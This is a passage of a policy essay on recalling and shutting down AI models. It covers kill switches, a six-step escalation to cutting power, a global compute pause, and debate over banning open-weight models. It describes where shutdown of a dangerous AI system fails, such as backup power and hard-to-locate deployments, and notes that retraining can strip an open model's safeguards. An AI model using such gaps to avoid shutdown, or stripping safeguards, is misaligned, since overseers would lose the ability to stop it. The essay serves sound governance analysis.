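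For a hosted model, the European Commission could have the provider stop serving customers in the EU, while customers elsewhere kept access. For an open-weight model, the provider could delete its own download page and ask other websites to do the same. It could not delete copies already downloaded, such as the one on Orange's servers, so a recall would achieve much less than it does for a car or a medicine.

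Colgan and colleagues found that US officials have no quick, lawful way to cut off the electricity to a dangerous AI system, which people often suggest doing if the company running it refuses to stop it or can't. They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, after monitoring, revoking the system's access, a shutdown by the developer, a shutdown by the data centre and disconnection from the internet. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them running in two recent events when they lost grid power. A court order to the data centre's operator would be a more realistic way to force a shutdown, but it takes time.

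The study covers only American law and cases where people know where the system is running. A running system is harder to find than the place where a developer trained it, because running a model takes far less computing power and can happen at smaller, less visible sites, such as a company's own server with eight or sixteen chips.

### Proposals for a general halt

A general halt requires many companies and governments to act together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above agreed safety thresholds anywhere in the world. It would combine technical limits on large computing clusters, chip tracing, and regulators who could enforce the rules. The paper draws on precedents such as agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

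This proposal concerns the training of new models, so a company could still hedge by running an existing open-weight model on a few chips. Anyone using that model to cause harm could also carry on. National AI programmes would be a bigger problem for the proposal, because every government that builds a large computing cluster, as the EU plans to, becomes another party that has to agree to a pause and accept inspections.

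*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers how governments could shut down AI systems already in use. It suggests tracking where chips are and what they compute, and limiting the spread of models beforehand. It also proposes circuit breakers for the stock market, the power grid and supply chains, to limit the damage a failing AI system does before anyone stops it. These measures would help regardless of who owned the model.

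US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) cite a poll in which half of American adults said that development should pause. They warn that lawmakers have not settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when.

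Other critics think a general off switch is unrealistic. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, told IT Brew that it would be like trying to shut down the internet worldwide. Hale (2026), in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, reports that the UK government rejected calls for a national kill switch because systems built in the United States would remain. That is a good objection to Britain acting alone, but a weaker one to Britain and the United States acting together.

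### Who should control the most capable models

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies should become more resilient instead of restricting who may have powerful AI. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce because the cost of building a given model is falling. They also argue that if the restrictions did work, a few companies would control the technology, and a failure at one of them could affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences that work no matter who has the model, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

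The disputes of 2026 support their concern about concentration. One order cut off customers around the world from Fable 5, and the government has never published its evidence. A federal judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, although an appeals court disagreed about the motive. OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor after a rival bought it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that a government kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack. He gives no evidence for that comparison, but the model above suggests a reason to worry. If a shutdown causes a loss of 2 instead of 10, a government also has less reason to avoid ordering one on poor grounds.

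Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives arguments for and against banning open-weight AI models. Open weights are the only way for people to own a model outright, without depending on a company's rules. But anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, including any training not to hack. The essay reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. It takes no side, and notes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral too.

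In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a law can't protect people from catastrophic risks if it permits every open model, no matter what the model can do. He is right that a complete exemption would leave a gap, since a criminal could choose an exempt model. The gap is small while open models can't do the things the law is meant to prevent, and it grows as they improve. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* accepts that nobody can contain a model after its release, but rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

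People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe would give these concerns less weight. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the measures needed are less sweeping than people on either side suggest. It claims no special knowledge of AI, but it doesn't dismiss the danger of criminals using powerful software. According to IISD, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also stresses resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure, so safety researchers and sceptics agree on part of what to do.

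Resilience takes time to build, which is a reason to keep the most capable models recallable for a while. A hospital can't repair every flaw in its software as soon as a new model can find them. If the developer keeps that model on its own servers, it can limit who uses it for hacking and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so developers and governments would have only that long to find and repair the flaws, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to do, before someone releases a similar open model, which nobody can recall.
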